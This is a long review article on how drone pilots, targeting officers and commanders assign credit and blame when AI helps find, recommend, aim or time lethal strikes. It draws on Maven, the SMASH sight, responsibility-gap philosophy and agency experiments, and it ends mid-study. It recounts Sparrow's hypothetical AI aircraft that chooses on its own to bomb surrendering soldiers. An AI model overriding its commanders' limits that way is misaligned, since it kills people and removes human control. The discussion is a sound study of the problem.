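# How human operators attribute credit and blame in AI-guided lethal action

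## What does it mean to take credit or blame when an AI helps to kill?

In psychology, attribution is the way people explain who or what caused an event. When an artificial intelligence (AI) has helped to find, choose or hit a human target, the explanation has to cover the person who approved or triggered the act, the officers above that person, the companies that built the machine, and the machine itself. Armed forces already use AI in all these ways, and a human operator usually makes the final decision. The operator may be a drone pilot, a rifleman or a targeting officer at a desk. Psychologists study how much credit or blame operators accept and how much other people assign to them, while philosophers and lawyers ask how much operators ought to bear. Direct evidence from real AI-guided strikes is scarce, and much of what researchers know comes from simulations, civilian tasks and drones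 without onboard AI.

### One strike, from detection to impact

The United States military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, whose lead contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the steps shown in public demonstrations. The imagined strike below follows those steps.

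A drone films a road. A program trained to recognise objects in images, called a computer-vision model, labels a truck as a missile launcher, and a yellow box appears around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst looks at the label and accepts it. A targeting officer selects the truck, and the software ranks the aircraft that could attack it. The officer compares their distance, fuel and time to strike, chooses the top-ranked one and orders the attack. The aircraft's crew release a homing missile, which steers itself into the truck. The officer watches the explosion through the drone's camera. Maven then helps to assess the damage, which is one of its three core functions, along with generating targets and matching munitions to them (Defense One, 2026).

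According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, about ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. By those figures, far fewer people work on each target than a generation ago, and their role may shrink further. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (2026) reports, based on talks with Palantir, that parts of the company's platform can run automatically until a human approves the target and the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave that approval over a phone or tablet link.

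### Four things the machine may do

An operator's part in a killing depends on which jobs the software has taken over. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists such jobs, from spotting possible targets to guiding a munition over the last stretch of its flight. For assigning credit and blame, they fall into four groups: finding a target, recommending a strike, aiming the weapon and choosing when to fire.

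In the imagined strike, the computer-vision model found the target. That left the analyst to judge whether its label was right, perhaps from the same footage the model had used.

Maven recommended the strike when it ranked the aircraft, but a recommendation can include more than a ranking. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, who said that Maven picked the friendly unit best placed to hit a given target and drew up courses of action for that unit, including the direction of attack and the munitions. An operator can reject these recommendations, but has to think of any alternative the software left out.

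Homing missiles aim themselves once a person has picked the target. Other weapons often combine aiming with another role, such as finding the target. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems), describes Israel's Harop, a munition that flies over an area, searches for targets that meet set criteria and destroys those it finds. Whoever launches it may therefore not know what it will hit.

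The clearest case of a machine controlling the timing of a shot is SMASH, a rifle sight from the Israeli company Smart Shooter. The sight draws a box around a target, the shooter locks on with a switch on the weapon, and the rifle then fires only when the sight is aligned for a hit, allowing for the target's movement (Wasserbly, 2023). Army Recognition, a defence news site, adds that the soldier applies pressure to the trigger while the system controls the exact moment of the shot. *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones* (Schogol, 2026) reports that the US Army placed a $10.7 million order for the 2000LE version in 2026. The Army wants the sights for shooting down drones, so their routine use involves no killing, but they also work on ground targets.

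When an AI finds or recommends targets, it shapes what the operator knows and which options come to mind, whereas an AI that aims or times the shot takes over work the operator would do by hand and eye. A soldier with a SMASH sight has seen and chosen the target but does not know exactly when the rifle will fire. The targeting officer knows exactly when she clicked, but may be relying entirely on the software to identify what was in the box.

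Official categories don't capture this difference. Under the directive, a weapon with any of these functions counts as semi-autonomous so long as an operator keeps control over the decision to select individual targets or specific groups of them. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself after activation counts as autonomous. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without quantifying what is appropriate, so a weapon can count as semi-autonomous whether its operator chooses carefully or clicks by reflex. Even specialists confuse the labels, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), published while an update of the directive was pending.

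### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose now that the boxed truck was a water tanker, and that its driver died.

Anything that made a difference to the outcome has *causal responsibility* for it. The driver would have lived without the false label, so the computer-vision model is one of the causes, along with the analyst, the officer, the aircrew and the missile's seeker. Being a cause does not by itself imply fault, since even a loose bolt can be a cause.

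*Moral responsibility* means deserving blame or praise. Most accounts require that a person had some control over what happened and could have known the consequences. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless for the damage if she drove carefully, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. By this standard, the targeting officer's blame depends on what she could have checked in the time she had.

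*Role-based responsibility* consists of the duties that come with a job. The analyst had a duty to check the label properly, whether or not anyone died, and the commander had a duty to give the cell enough training and enough time to check. The Department of Defense assigns this kind of responsibility in advance. Under one of its AI principles, personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI.

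*Legal responsibility* is what a court or tribunal can impose under its rules. Oimann and Salatino (2025) note that direct criminal liability requires intent or recklessness, as well as a direct causal link between act and outcome. An officer who made an honest mistake about a tanker probably didn't act with intent or recklessness. Some legal writers want strict liability for autonomous weapons, which would remove the need to prove fault.

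The same questions arise when a strike succeeds. If the truck was a launcher, its destruction may have saved a convoy, and it is unclear how much praise the officer deserves for accepting the top item on a list. Most philosophical writing deals with harm and leaves credit aside.

Self-attribution is the credit or blame that operators assign to themselves, while observer attribution is what everyone else assigns to the operator, the commander, the maker or the machine. Oimann and Salatino treat these as an insider's and an outsider's view. The two can differ. An officer may blame herself for a death for which nobody else blames her. Or she may feel very little guilt while observers blame her for the whole failure because she is the nearest human being, a position that the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the moral crumple zone.

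### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, described one reason why operators might feel too little responsibility. She called it a *moral buffer*, meaning the distance that a device places between an operator and the moral weight of an act. Part of that distance is physical, and ordering a strike through a screen can feel like any other task done on one. Cummings argued that automation adds to the distance because people come to treat the computer's recommendation as a kind of authority and shift some responsibility for the decision onto the computer.

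The moral buffer is a claim about feelings, which experiments could confirm or refute. It is easily confused with the claim that nobody is fairly to blame, but either can be true without the other. An officer who has ample time and good information, and who approves a bad strike without feeling guilty, has a moral buffer and is still fully to blame. An analyst may feel crushing guilt over a wrong label but deserve no blame because the error was impossible to spot.

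### The responsibility gap

The claim about fairness goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias. In 2004 he described machines that learn, so their behaviour changes after they leave the factory in ways that are hard to predict. He argued that when such a machine does harm, the usual ways of assigning responsibility offend our sense of justice because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" (quoted in Calderonio, 2025, *The Start Button Problem*). He called this a responsibility gap.

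Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He imagined an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine does this for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argued that the programmer and the commanding officer did not control the choice, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The machine cannot be blamed either, since responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and a machine cannot suffer. Kneer and Christen restate the argument as two premises, that self-learning autonomous systems cannot bear moral responsibility and that in some situations no human can justly bear it for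 them. If both hold, no one can justly be held responsible for some wrongs. Sparrow concluded that such weapons must be prohibited, because just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths.

His aircraft is very different from the strike on the tanker, in which people approved the label, the target and the attack. The second premise is harder to defend when people make each of those decisions. Oimann's distinction between easy and hard cases helps show where it still holds. In an easy case, someone used the weapon to commit a crime, or programmed it to commit one, and that person is responsible. In a hard case, harm occurs although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. A decision-support system, which ranks or recommends while a person formally decides, produces a hard case when the model errs in a way that no reasonable check would have exposed in the time allowed. The operator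 then formally had control but lacked the knowledge needed to exercise it meaningfully.

Calderonio's thought experiment is about a person with even less to do. A car factory runs by itself once someone presses a start button. One day the robots find a part missing and, instead of stopping, redesign the car to work without it. The person who pressed the button could neither foresee nor control this, and Calderonio allows that it may be too much to hold that person responsible for the whole result. But he denies that the robots decided anything, since they only executed a program that allowed for such changes from the start. The comparison is uncomfortable for an operator who approves strikes at speed, because starting a process gives a person some responsibility for its result but leaves open how much.

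Other philosophers deny that the gap exists. According to Oimann and Salatino, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that people see a gap only because they compare the actual case with one in which a human pilot did the same thing, and find that the blame the pilot would have received is missing. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp see no good reason to use the pilot's case as the standard.

### Can command responsibility fill the gap?

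Many lawyers and some philosophers reply that armies solved this problem long ago by holding commanders responsible for subordinates who make their own decisions. The doctrine of command responsibility, set out in Article 28 of the Statute of the International Criminal Court, generally makes superiors liable if they had actual control over a subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the subordinate's crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Because the doctrine punishes a failure to act, the prosecutor need not show that the commander directly caused the harm. If an AI counts as a subordinate, a human who supervises it can be held responsible.

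Oimann and Salatino find the reply sound in theory but doubtful in practice, partly because of what commanders feel. They cite a 2018 experiment by Emilie Caspar and colleagues in which volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim, and the commander told the agent to give the victim painful shocks. Agents under orders showed a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effect, than agents who chose freely. Commanders also showed a weaker sense of agency when they gave orders than when they gave the shocks themselves. In a 2021 study by Caspar's group, however, commanders rated themselves more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than when they gave them to a human. These findings are compatible, because a commander may feel less agency than someone who acts alone and still feel more responsible when there is no human subordinate to share the responsibility.

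Another doubt is whether commanders can take over all the responsibility for what a machine does. Oimann and Salatino think commanders are responsible for deploying a machine that might do harm, but that part of the responsibility for the harm it actually does never reaches them. A human subordinate would bear that part, but no one bears it when the subordinate is a machine, so the gap that worries Sparrow stays partly open. They also fear that the doctrine could backfire. Once machines rank as subordinates, superiors can blame them, and may delegate more to them for that reason.

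None of this shows that commanders should go free. Oimann and Salatino insist that people can be responsible without feeling that they are. They point out that we already hold commanders answerable for human troops, whatever the commanders feel, so that they will supervise them. They give the example of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom an American military commission sentenced to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. The prosecution showed no evidence that he had ordered the crimes or known of them, and he said that broken communications had kept him from controlling his men. The case is still controversial because his control and knowledge were in doubt, but whether he felt responsible was not an issue.

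AI strains the doctrine most in its requirements of control and knowledge. A contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, observed in 2026 that commanders must already exercise command responsibility for AI-derived target recommendations they did not produce. A commander may have reason to know that a model mislabels some trucks but be unable to tell which ones. The doctrine also presupposes a crime by a subordinate, and in the tanker case, an analyst who accepts a plausible label in good faith has committed none. Command responsibility therefore applies better to Sparrow's massacre than to ordinary error, which is probably the more common way for AI-guided strikes to go wrong.

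### Asking people: responsibility ratings

Researchers can find out how responsible operators feel by asking for a *responsibility rating*, in which a person rates his or her own responsibility on a scale. Kneer and Christen used a seven-point scale, from "not responsible at all" to "completely responsible", and asked separately about causal and moral responsibility, for the pilot and for the commander. Their respondents were onlookers judging a story, but the same scale works for self-attribution. Other researchers ask about control, which is related but different, because an officer can feel fully in control of a click and still not think the death was her doing.

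Ratings measure credit and blame directly, but people adjust their answers to look good, to themselves as well as to others. Oimann and Salatino name two distortions, social desirability (giving the answer that looks good) and self-serving bias (taking more responsibility for successes than for failures). A serving officer who knows that "I take full responsibility" is the proper answer may give it by reflex. Unless the question asks for shares, a high rating for one party also does not imply a low one for another, since a respondent can give the officer, the commander and the maker six out of seven each. Engineers have proposed calculating the operator's share instead, with a measure based on entropy.

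### Timing people: temporal binding

The main indirect measure is *temporal binding*, the tendency to judge the time between one's own action and its effect as shorter than it was. Researchers can test for it without using the word "responsible". *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes the classic test. A participant watches a fast clock hand, presses a key, hears a tone a moment later, and reports where the hand stood at the press or at the tone. The two reported times shift towards each other when the press is voluntary and away from each other when the movement is involuntary. In newer versions, participants estimate the interval directly or hold down a key for as long as they think it lasted.

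The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. The tone always follows the press by 250 milliseconds (ms). A participant judges the interval to be 200 ms when she chose to press and 235 ms when a machine made the press, so the compression is 50 ms in the first case and 15 ms in the second. Researchers care about the difference, 35 ms, because someone who underestimates every short interval would show compression in both cases. If she presses on the advice of an AI and judges the interval to be 225 ms, the compression is 25 ms, only 10 ms more than for the machine's press. A researcher would report a weaker sense of agency under advice, but could not conclude that she feels 10/35 as responsible, because nobody has shown that milliseconds convert into shares of blame.

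Oimann and Salatino prefer binding to ratings because it is harder to fake, but there is good evidence that the two measure different things. In the first online experiment of *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (2026), Le, Burke and Bayliss had 142 people stop a growing circle before they lost too many points. Participants worked sometimes alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a program that could also stop the circle. With Bobby, they reported less control but showed stronger binding, so researchers using only one of the measures would have reached the opposite conclusion from those using only the other. A second experiment showed that Bobby had to be able to act to produce the effect; its presence alone was not enough. Le and colleagues suggest that ratings capture a conscious judgment about who was responsible, while binding reflects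 how strongly the mind links an action to its effect.

Researchers also disagree on a more basic question, reviewed by Le and colleagues, of whether binding has to do with intention at all. Buehner in 2012 and Kirsch and colleagues in 2019 found binding in chains of cause and effect where nobody acted on purpose. Suzuki and colleagues found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements in 2019, though Wiesing and Zimmermann reported the contrary in 2024. It may be that any two events seem closer in time when people believe one caused the other. Scott and colleagues defended the measure in 2022, provided that the causal link is the same in every condition. In the invented example, they could say that the machine's press caused the tone just as surely as the participant's did, so the extra 35 ms must come from having chosen. A sceptic would answer that people may be surer of a causal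 link when they make the press themselves.

This matters for weapons because an AI can change both things at once. With a sight that holds back the shot, the soldier no longer chooses exactly when to fire, and the delay between trigger and shot becomes irregular. If binding fell, either change could be the reason. The length of the delay matters too, since Limerick and colleagues note that researchers usually measure binding over less than a second and that it may not suit tasks on much longer timescales. A rifle shot fits within that window, but a missile may take minutes to arrive. Binding could then measure how closely an officer connects her click with the screen's response, but not with the explosion.

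## What happens to the feeling of having acted when a machine helps to aim, time or choose?

Psychologists and engineers have studied machine help using computer mice, robot arms, flight simulators and electrodes on the forearm. None of these tasks involved killing. The worst possible outcome was an accident to a simulated aircraft, and most participants risked only a missed target or some lost points. But unlike a real strike, these tasks let an experimenter give the machine one part of an act, leave the rest to the person, and see whether the feeling of having acted changes.

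### Help with aiming

In *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), Coyle, Moore and colleagues asked people to use a mouse to hit one of two identical targets, one on each side of a screen. Participants chose which target to hit and when to move. A program pulled the pointer towards the nearer target, and the researchers set the pull to none, mild, medium or high. At the high setting, the pointer continued to the target even if the participant stopped moving the mouse. Each hit caused a beep after 150, 400 or 700 ms, and the participant estimated the delay.

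On average, the 24 people in the analysis underestimated the delay by 17 ms without help and by 16 ms with mild help. They overestimated it by 10 ms with medium help and by 5 ms with high help. The sense of agency held steady up to the mild setting, dropped between mild and medium, and stayed down, whereas Coyle and colleagues had expected it to fall a little with each increase in help. They suggest that there is a tipping point, below which a computer can help people without weakening their sense of having acted themselves.

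The evidence for that shape is weak. The drop is 26 ms, individual participants differed by much more than that, and the overall difference between the four settings was only just statistically significant. The program also hardly ever misidentified the target a person wanted, so the experiment can't show what happens when aiming help pulls towards the wrong one.

The physical action people use to give a command may affect their sense of agency as much as the machine's help does. In a separate experiment with 18 people, Coyle and colleagues found binding of 109 ms when participants caused a beep by tapping their own forearm, compared with 43 ms when they pressed a key. An officer who clicks on a screen and a soldier who squeezes a trigger might therefore feel different degrees of agency even if they use the same software.

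Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, moved from a pointer to a physical machine. They had 24 people steer a robot arm to a small can with a joystick while a program steered too. A single number, α, set the program's share:

executed command = α × program's command + (1 − α) × person's command

At α = 0 the person steered alone, and at α = 0.5 the person's and the program's commands counted equally. At α = 1 the program chose the whole path, although the arm still moved only while the person pushed the joystick. Participants tried α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 without knowing which setting was in use. They then rated whether the arm had obeyed them and whether they had caused its movement.

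Participants' agency ratings fell as the program's share rose. Follow-up tests suggested that most of the change came in the middle of the range, which resembles the step in the mouse experiment. More help also made the arm's path more direct, and across all trials longer paths went with higher agency ratings (r = 0.52). Collier and colleagues see a possible trade-off between performance and agency. But α affected both, so the correlation doesn't show that performing well itself makes people feel less in charge. In some trials with strong help, people took a nearly direct path and still rated their agency above the midpoint of the scale.

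The participants also did not insist on keeping control when a later task let them set α themselves with a dial. They left nearly everything to the program in about a fifth of 192 trials and steered alone in fewer than one in twenty. In more than half the trials, α stayed close to 0.5, where the dial started, so many people may not have bothered to turn it.

Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, reached a more favourable conclusion about help that suits the task. Their 22 participants moved a handle to one of three targets while a motor pushed it towards the right target, pushed it towards a wrong one, or did nothing. The cursor on the screen lagged behind the hand by 300, 500 or 700 ms, and participants estimated the lag. Endo and colleagues report that people felt stronger agency with suitable help, although they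 supplied slightly less of the force that moved the handle (77 per cent, against 80 per cent when the motor pushed the wrong way).

Their figures support a narrower claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated their agency at 0.56 with the wrong push, 0.68 with the right push and 0.76 with no push. The difference between the right and wrong pushes was not statistically significant, and even the right push was rated below no push. The binding results were more favourable to assistance, since people underestimated the lag by 78 ms with the right push, 56 ms with none and 47 ms with the wrong one. But across the three lags combined, differences of that size could well have arisen by chance. Collier and colleagues cite other studies in which automation raised the sense of agency. In one of them, people took credit for an improvement they knew came from assistance.

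A common theory, the comparator model, may explain why some kinds of help weaken the feeling of having acted more than others. Under this theory, the brain predicts the result of each movement and compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match, the person feels that the movement was his or her own. In the robot-arm study, Collier and colleagues measured the angle between the direction a person commanded and the direction the arm went, and larger angles tended to go with lower ratings. A shove towards the wrong target produces much more mismatch than a mild pull towards a target the person has already chosen. If the theory holds for weapons, a soldier whose sight tracks the target he locked onto should still feel that he did the aiming, but the feeling should weaken when the aim visibly departs from where he points.

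### Help with timing

A machine can also control when a person acts. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, did this with electrical muscle stimulation, in which a pulse through the skin makes a muscle contract. Twelve people rested a hand above a touchscreen and tried to tap a target as soon as it appeared. On every trial, a pulse made the ring finger tap at a random moment between 200 ms before the target appeared and 400 ms after. Participants then rated the tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

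The average rating was 1.25 when the pulse came just as the target appeared, far too early for a human reaction, and 6.81 when the pulse came close to the time at which people would have tapped anyway. Taps that came up to 80 ms sooner than the person could have managed alone still averaged 5.13, but taps about 160 ms early averaged only 1.89. The S-shaped curve that Kasahara and colleagues fitted to the ratings crossed the halfway point at 78 ms. Some participants switched sharply from "I did it" to "I did not", while others were often unsure. One participant said after the session that he had not noticed the machine moving him on the trials he rated 7.

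In a second study with 12 new people, Kasahara and colleagues tested whether this feeling required an intention. They sent the pulse 160 ms after the target appeared. When participants were told to relax, they gave an average rating of 1.1. When they were trying to tap, they gave a significantly higher rating for the same pulse at the same moment, though still lower than for a tap they made themselves while feeling only a harmless tingle. So people took partial ownership of a movement that a machine had started, provided they had been about to make it. The researchers did not use binding because people often pressed again after the pulse, and it would have been unclear which movement the measure reflected.

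Neither study let people decide for themselves whether to tap, but an operator must also be able to hold fire. *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) added that possibility by having 12 participants tap when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. In one condition, the pulse came at a fixed time whatever the colour. In the other, the device waited for the electrical signal that a muscle gives off just before it moves, and only then sent a pulse to speed up the contraction.

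| Trial | Felt control, fixed-time pulse (1–7) | Felt control, pulse after the person's own muscle signal (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Green light: tap | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Red light: keep still | 1.5 | 6.1 |

With the fixed pulse, people rarely kept still on red, since the machine moved the finger for them. Their ratings were low even on green, when the machine did what they wanted, and half said they were confused about who started the movement. Three lost interest in the task during the trials they could not control, one of whom said he had stopped paying attention. The device that waited for the muscle signal gained only about 23 ms in a simple reaction test, but it left the decision to the person.

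The SMASH rifle sight resembles the waiting device in that it fires only after the soldier has pressed the trigger. But it delays the shot, whereas both kinds of stimulation make the movement happen earlier. Neither Tanaka and colleagues nor Kasahara's group tested a delay. Their results apply more directly to a weapon that acts on its own schedule unless a person stops it in time. If people cannot stop it in practice, they may soon no longer feel that the act is theirs, and may also stop watching.

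Automation often takes over the steps before an act as well as the act itself. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, separated these steps in a flight simulator. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise watched their aircraft follow a route until another aircraft blocked it. The computer always detected the conflict. At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level, the computer chose the heading. At the third, it also dialled the heading in, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the computer did all three steps while the participant watched. After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked.

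Participants judged the delay to be longer at every step up in automation, so binding weakened each time. Their ratings of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, on a scale from 0 to 3, also fell at every step. The first three levels all ended with the same button press, yet people felt less agency when they had not chosen the heading, and less still when they had not dialled it in. The third level is the closest of these tasks to approving a strike prepared by software with one click, although participants were steering a simulated aircraft away from danger.

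The two measures agreed closely, with an average correlation of −0.84 between the estimated delay and the causal rating. This is less impressive than it looks because Berberian and colleagues calculated each person's correlation from only four points, one for each level of automation, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly over four points. The sample was also small, and each person gave only one causal rating per level. Automation changed the estimates at 1.5 and 2.25 seconds but not at 0.75, although other researchers had found weaker binding at longer delays. Binding may therefore suit slower tasks better than researchers had assumed, though a missile's flight lasts far longer than 2.25 seconds.

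### Help with choosing

Berberian's computer took away the choice of heading entirely. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, varied how many options people had left. They had 274 people oversee an autonomous delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and an alarm sounded. Ten seconds later, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

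In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. Those with a single action felt clearly less responsible than those with two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly. The single-action group also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it.

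As long as participants had at least two options, they felt about as responsible as people with the full menu, even though no choice would have saved the drone. In targeting software, a menu of two may therefore be enough to make an operator feel responsible for an outcome that neither option could have changed. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to add such pseudo-choices, and argue that such oversight is neither effective nor morally responsible.

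Participants chose correctly more often when the AI left them only one action than when it left them more than one, but those with two actions did no better than those with six. The AI therefore improved decisions only when it left a single action, which was also when people stopped feeling responsible for their decisions.

It is less clear whether the responsibility that people shed went to the machine. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgments about the AI and its developer did not change between the groups. Their results show no significant change for the developer, but they do show a significant one for the AI (H = 11.35, p < .01), between the groups with one and six available actions. They describe that difference as greater variation among people with one action, which leaves open whether those people blamed the AI more. If they did, some of the responsibility moved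 from person to machine; otherwise, people with no choice felt less responsible and nobody else was held more responsible, much as in a responsibility gap.

The task is a limited guide to strikes because participants could not save the drone by rejecting every action. They did so in fewer than two decisions in a hundred. But if an officer rejects the only target on her screen, the people in the truck live. Approving or refusing a single target is therefore a more meaningful choice than the single action in this experiment, so long as she has the time and information to refuse. The participants were also online volunteers whose mistakes had no real consequences.

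### A partner that could have acted

An AI can affect a choice without restricting it, simply by being able to act first. Researchers had already found that people feel less control over an outcome when another person could also have stepped in. Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues, in *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot interaction* (2018), replaced the other person with Cozmo, a small toy-like robot. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one’s own sense of agency* (2020), then tested which aspect of the robot mattered.

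In the first of three experiments, 30 people watched a balloon swell towards a pin on a screen. They could stop it by tapping a cube. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it burst. They played alone in half the blocks. In the others, a robot could tap its own cube, and was programmed to do so on up to 60 per cent of trials if the person waited long enough. After each trial, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 8.

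In a game studied by Ciardo and colleagues, people who stopped a balloon themselves felt less control when a robot could also have acted than when they played alone, although the robot did nothing on those trials. A human partner lowered ratings of control about as much as the robot, but an air pump with the same influence on the game did not. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on people seeing the partner as something that acts with a purpose. On their account, wondering what the partner will do makes it harder to decide, which reduces the sense of control.

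In their growing-circle task, Le and colleagues replaced the robot with a program called Bobby, shown only as a smiling face on the screen, and added a measure of binding. Among the 123 people analysed in the first experiment, the average rating of control fell from 69 out of 100 when they worked alone to 63 with Bobby. Among the 102 in the second, it fell from 72 to 62. When Bobby could only watch, the average was 70, not reliably different from working alone.

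Binding, by contrast, was stronger with Bobby. In the first experiment, participants held down a key to reproduce the delay between a tone and a change of colour. They reproduced 98 per cent of the true delay when alone and 91 per cent with Bobby, or about 780 and 730 ms for a delay of 800 ms. In the second experiment, the figures were 89 and 84 per cent.

Over both experiments, the evidence was much stronger for a fall in felt control, which the data favoured by a factor of more than 1,000, than for a change in binding, which they favoured by a factor of only about 3. When Bobby only watched, participants reproduced 87 per cent of the delay, which was not reliably different from either of the other conditions in that experiment. It is therefore fairly safe to say that a partner must be able to act to lower felt control, but only a reasonable guess that it must be able to act to strengthen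 binding.

Targeting software that only recommends a strike is somewhat like Bobby as a watcher, since a person still has to act on the recommendation. A weapon that can fire by itself while an operator may also fire is closer to the Bobby that could stop the circle. By that comparison, operators should feel less control with the weapon than with the software. The comparison is loose because, unlike Bobby, software that recommends strikes also shapes what the operator knows.

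### Why ratings and binding can move in opposite directions

Le and colleagues' main explanation is that Bobby gave participants an extra option. Alone, they had to press or lose the maximum number of points. With Bobby, they could also wait and hope that the program would act, so pressing became a real choice. Barlas and Obhi found in 2013 that people feel a stronger sense of agency when they have more actions to choose from. The extra option would therefore strengthen binding, but it also meant that the outcome no longer depended on the participant alone, which would lower a considered judgment of control.

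They also suggest that people register their own actions more strongly when somebody else could have caused the same effect. A third possibility is that the extra mental effort of working with a partner distorted people's sense of time. This fits the data badly, because earlier research had linked greater mental effort to weaker binding.

The stronger binding with Bobby might also be explained by determination rather than partnership. Le and colleagues calculated binding only from trials in which the participant pressed, and in the first experiment people pressed on 82 per cent of trials alone but on only 68 per cent with Bobby. The presses they did make with Bobby may have been the more determined ones. The researchers found that people who pressed more often did not differ in binding from people who pressed less often. That is reassuring, but a comparison between people can't show whether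 the trials on which a given person pressed were unusual.

If the explanation from choice is right, it also accounts for the flight simulator results, where the two measures fell together. Each increase in automation there took something away from the participant without adding an option. With Bobby, participants lost sole control but gained the option of waiting. An AI that reduces an operator's options to one should therefore lower both measures, while an AI that could act in the operator's place should lower felt control but strengthen binding.

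None of these experiments tested that prediction, and their ratings make it harder to assess because the researchers asked different questions. Le's and Ciardo's participants rated their control over an outcome, Berberian's rated how strongly they had caused a manoeuvre, and Kasahara's rated whether they had made a movement at all. A person can honestly report little control because a partner might have stepped in, and still accept full responsibility for pressing the button. Only Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility, and they did not measure binding.

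## Does AI advice change the decision to kill?

A person's sense of agency does not show whether the machine changed what that person did. Suppose two officers each approve the strike on the water tanker. The first already thought the truck was a missile launcher when the software labelled it as one. The second thought it was a tanker until she saw the label. Both may feel that the decision was theirs, but without the software, only the second would have spared the driver.

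This matters for blame because responsibility requires control, as Christen, Burri and colleagues note in *Who is controlling whom?* (2023). The label is little excuse for the first officer, but it may excuse the second if she could not have checked it before giving way. Nobody can rerun a real strike without the software, so researchers use simulations to measure how often advice changes people's decisions.

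### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. The second officer made an error of *commission*, which means acting on bad advice, sometimes despite seeing evidence against it. An error of *omission* means missing what the machine does not flag, as when an analyst looks only where the software has drawn a box and overlooks a family standing beside the truck. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues trace over-reliance partly to Cummings's moral buffer, since an operator who defers to a machine can expect to feel less guilt if things go wrong.

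The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment. Either tendency can be deadly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries misidentified aircraft and crews followed an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Three people died. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case of aversion. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

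Changing one's mind on advice is sensible if the adviser is usually right. A count of changed decisions therefore can't show whether people made errors unless it is considered together with what they could know about the advice.

### A robot, a moral adviser and a set of labels

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest effect. In its first experiment, 135 students played drone operators. The researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 rounds, students saw eight aerial photographs for 650 ms each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The student said which symbol it had carried, heard a humanoid robot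 agree or disagree, answered again, and then fired a missile or withdrew. The students did not know that the robot disagreed at random in half the rounds.

When the robot disagreed, students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their decision about lethal force went against their first identification in 61.9 per cent. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. When the robot agreed, they changed their identification in only 1.2 per cent of cases.

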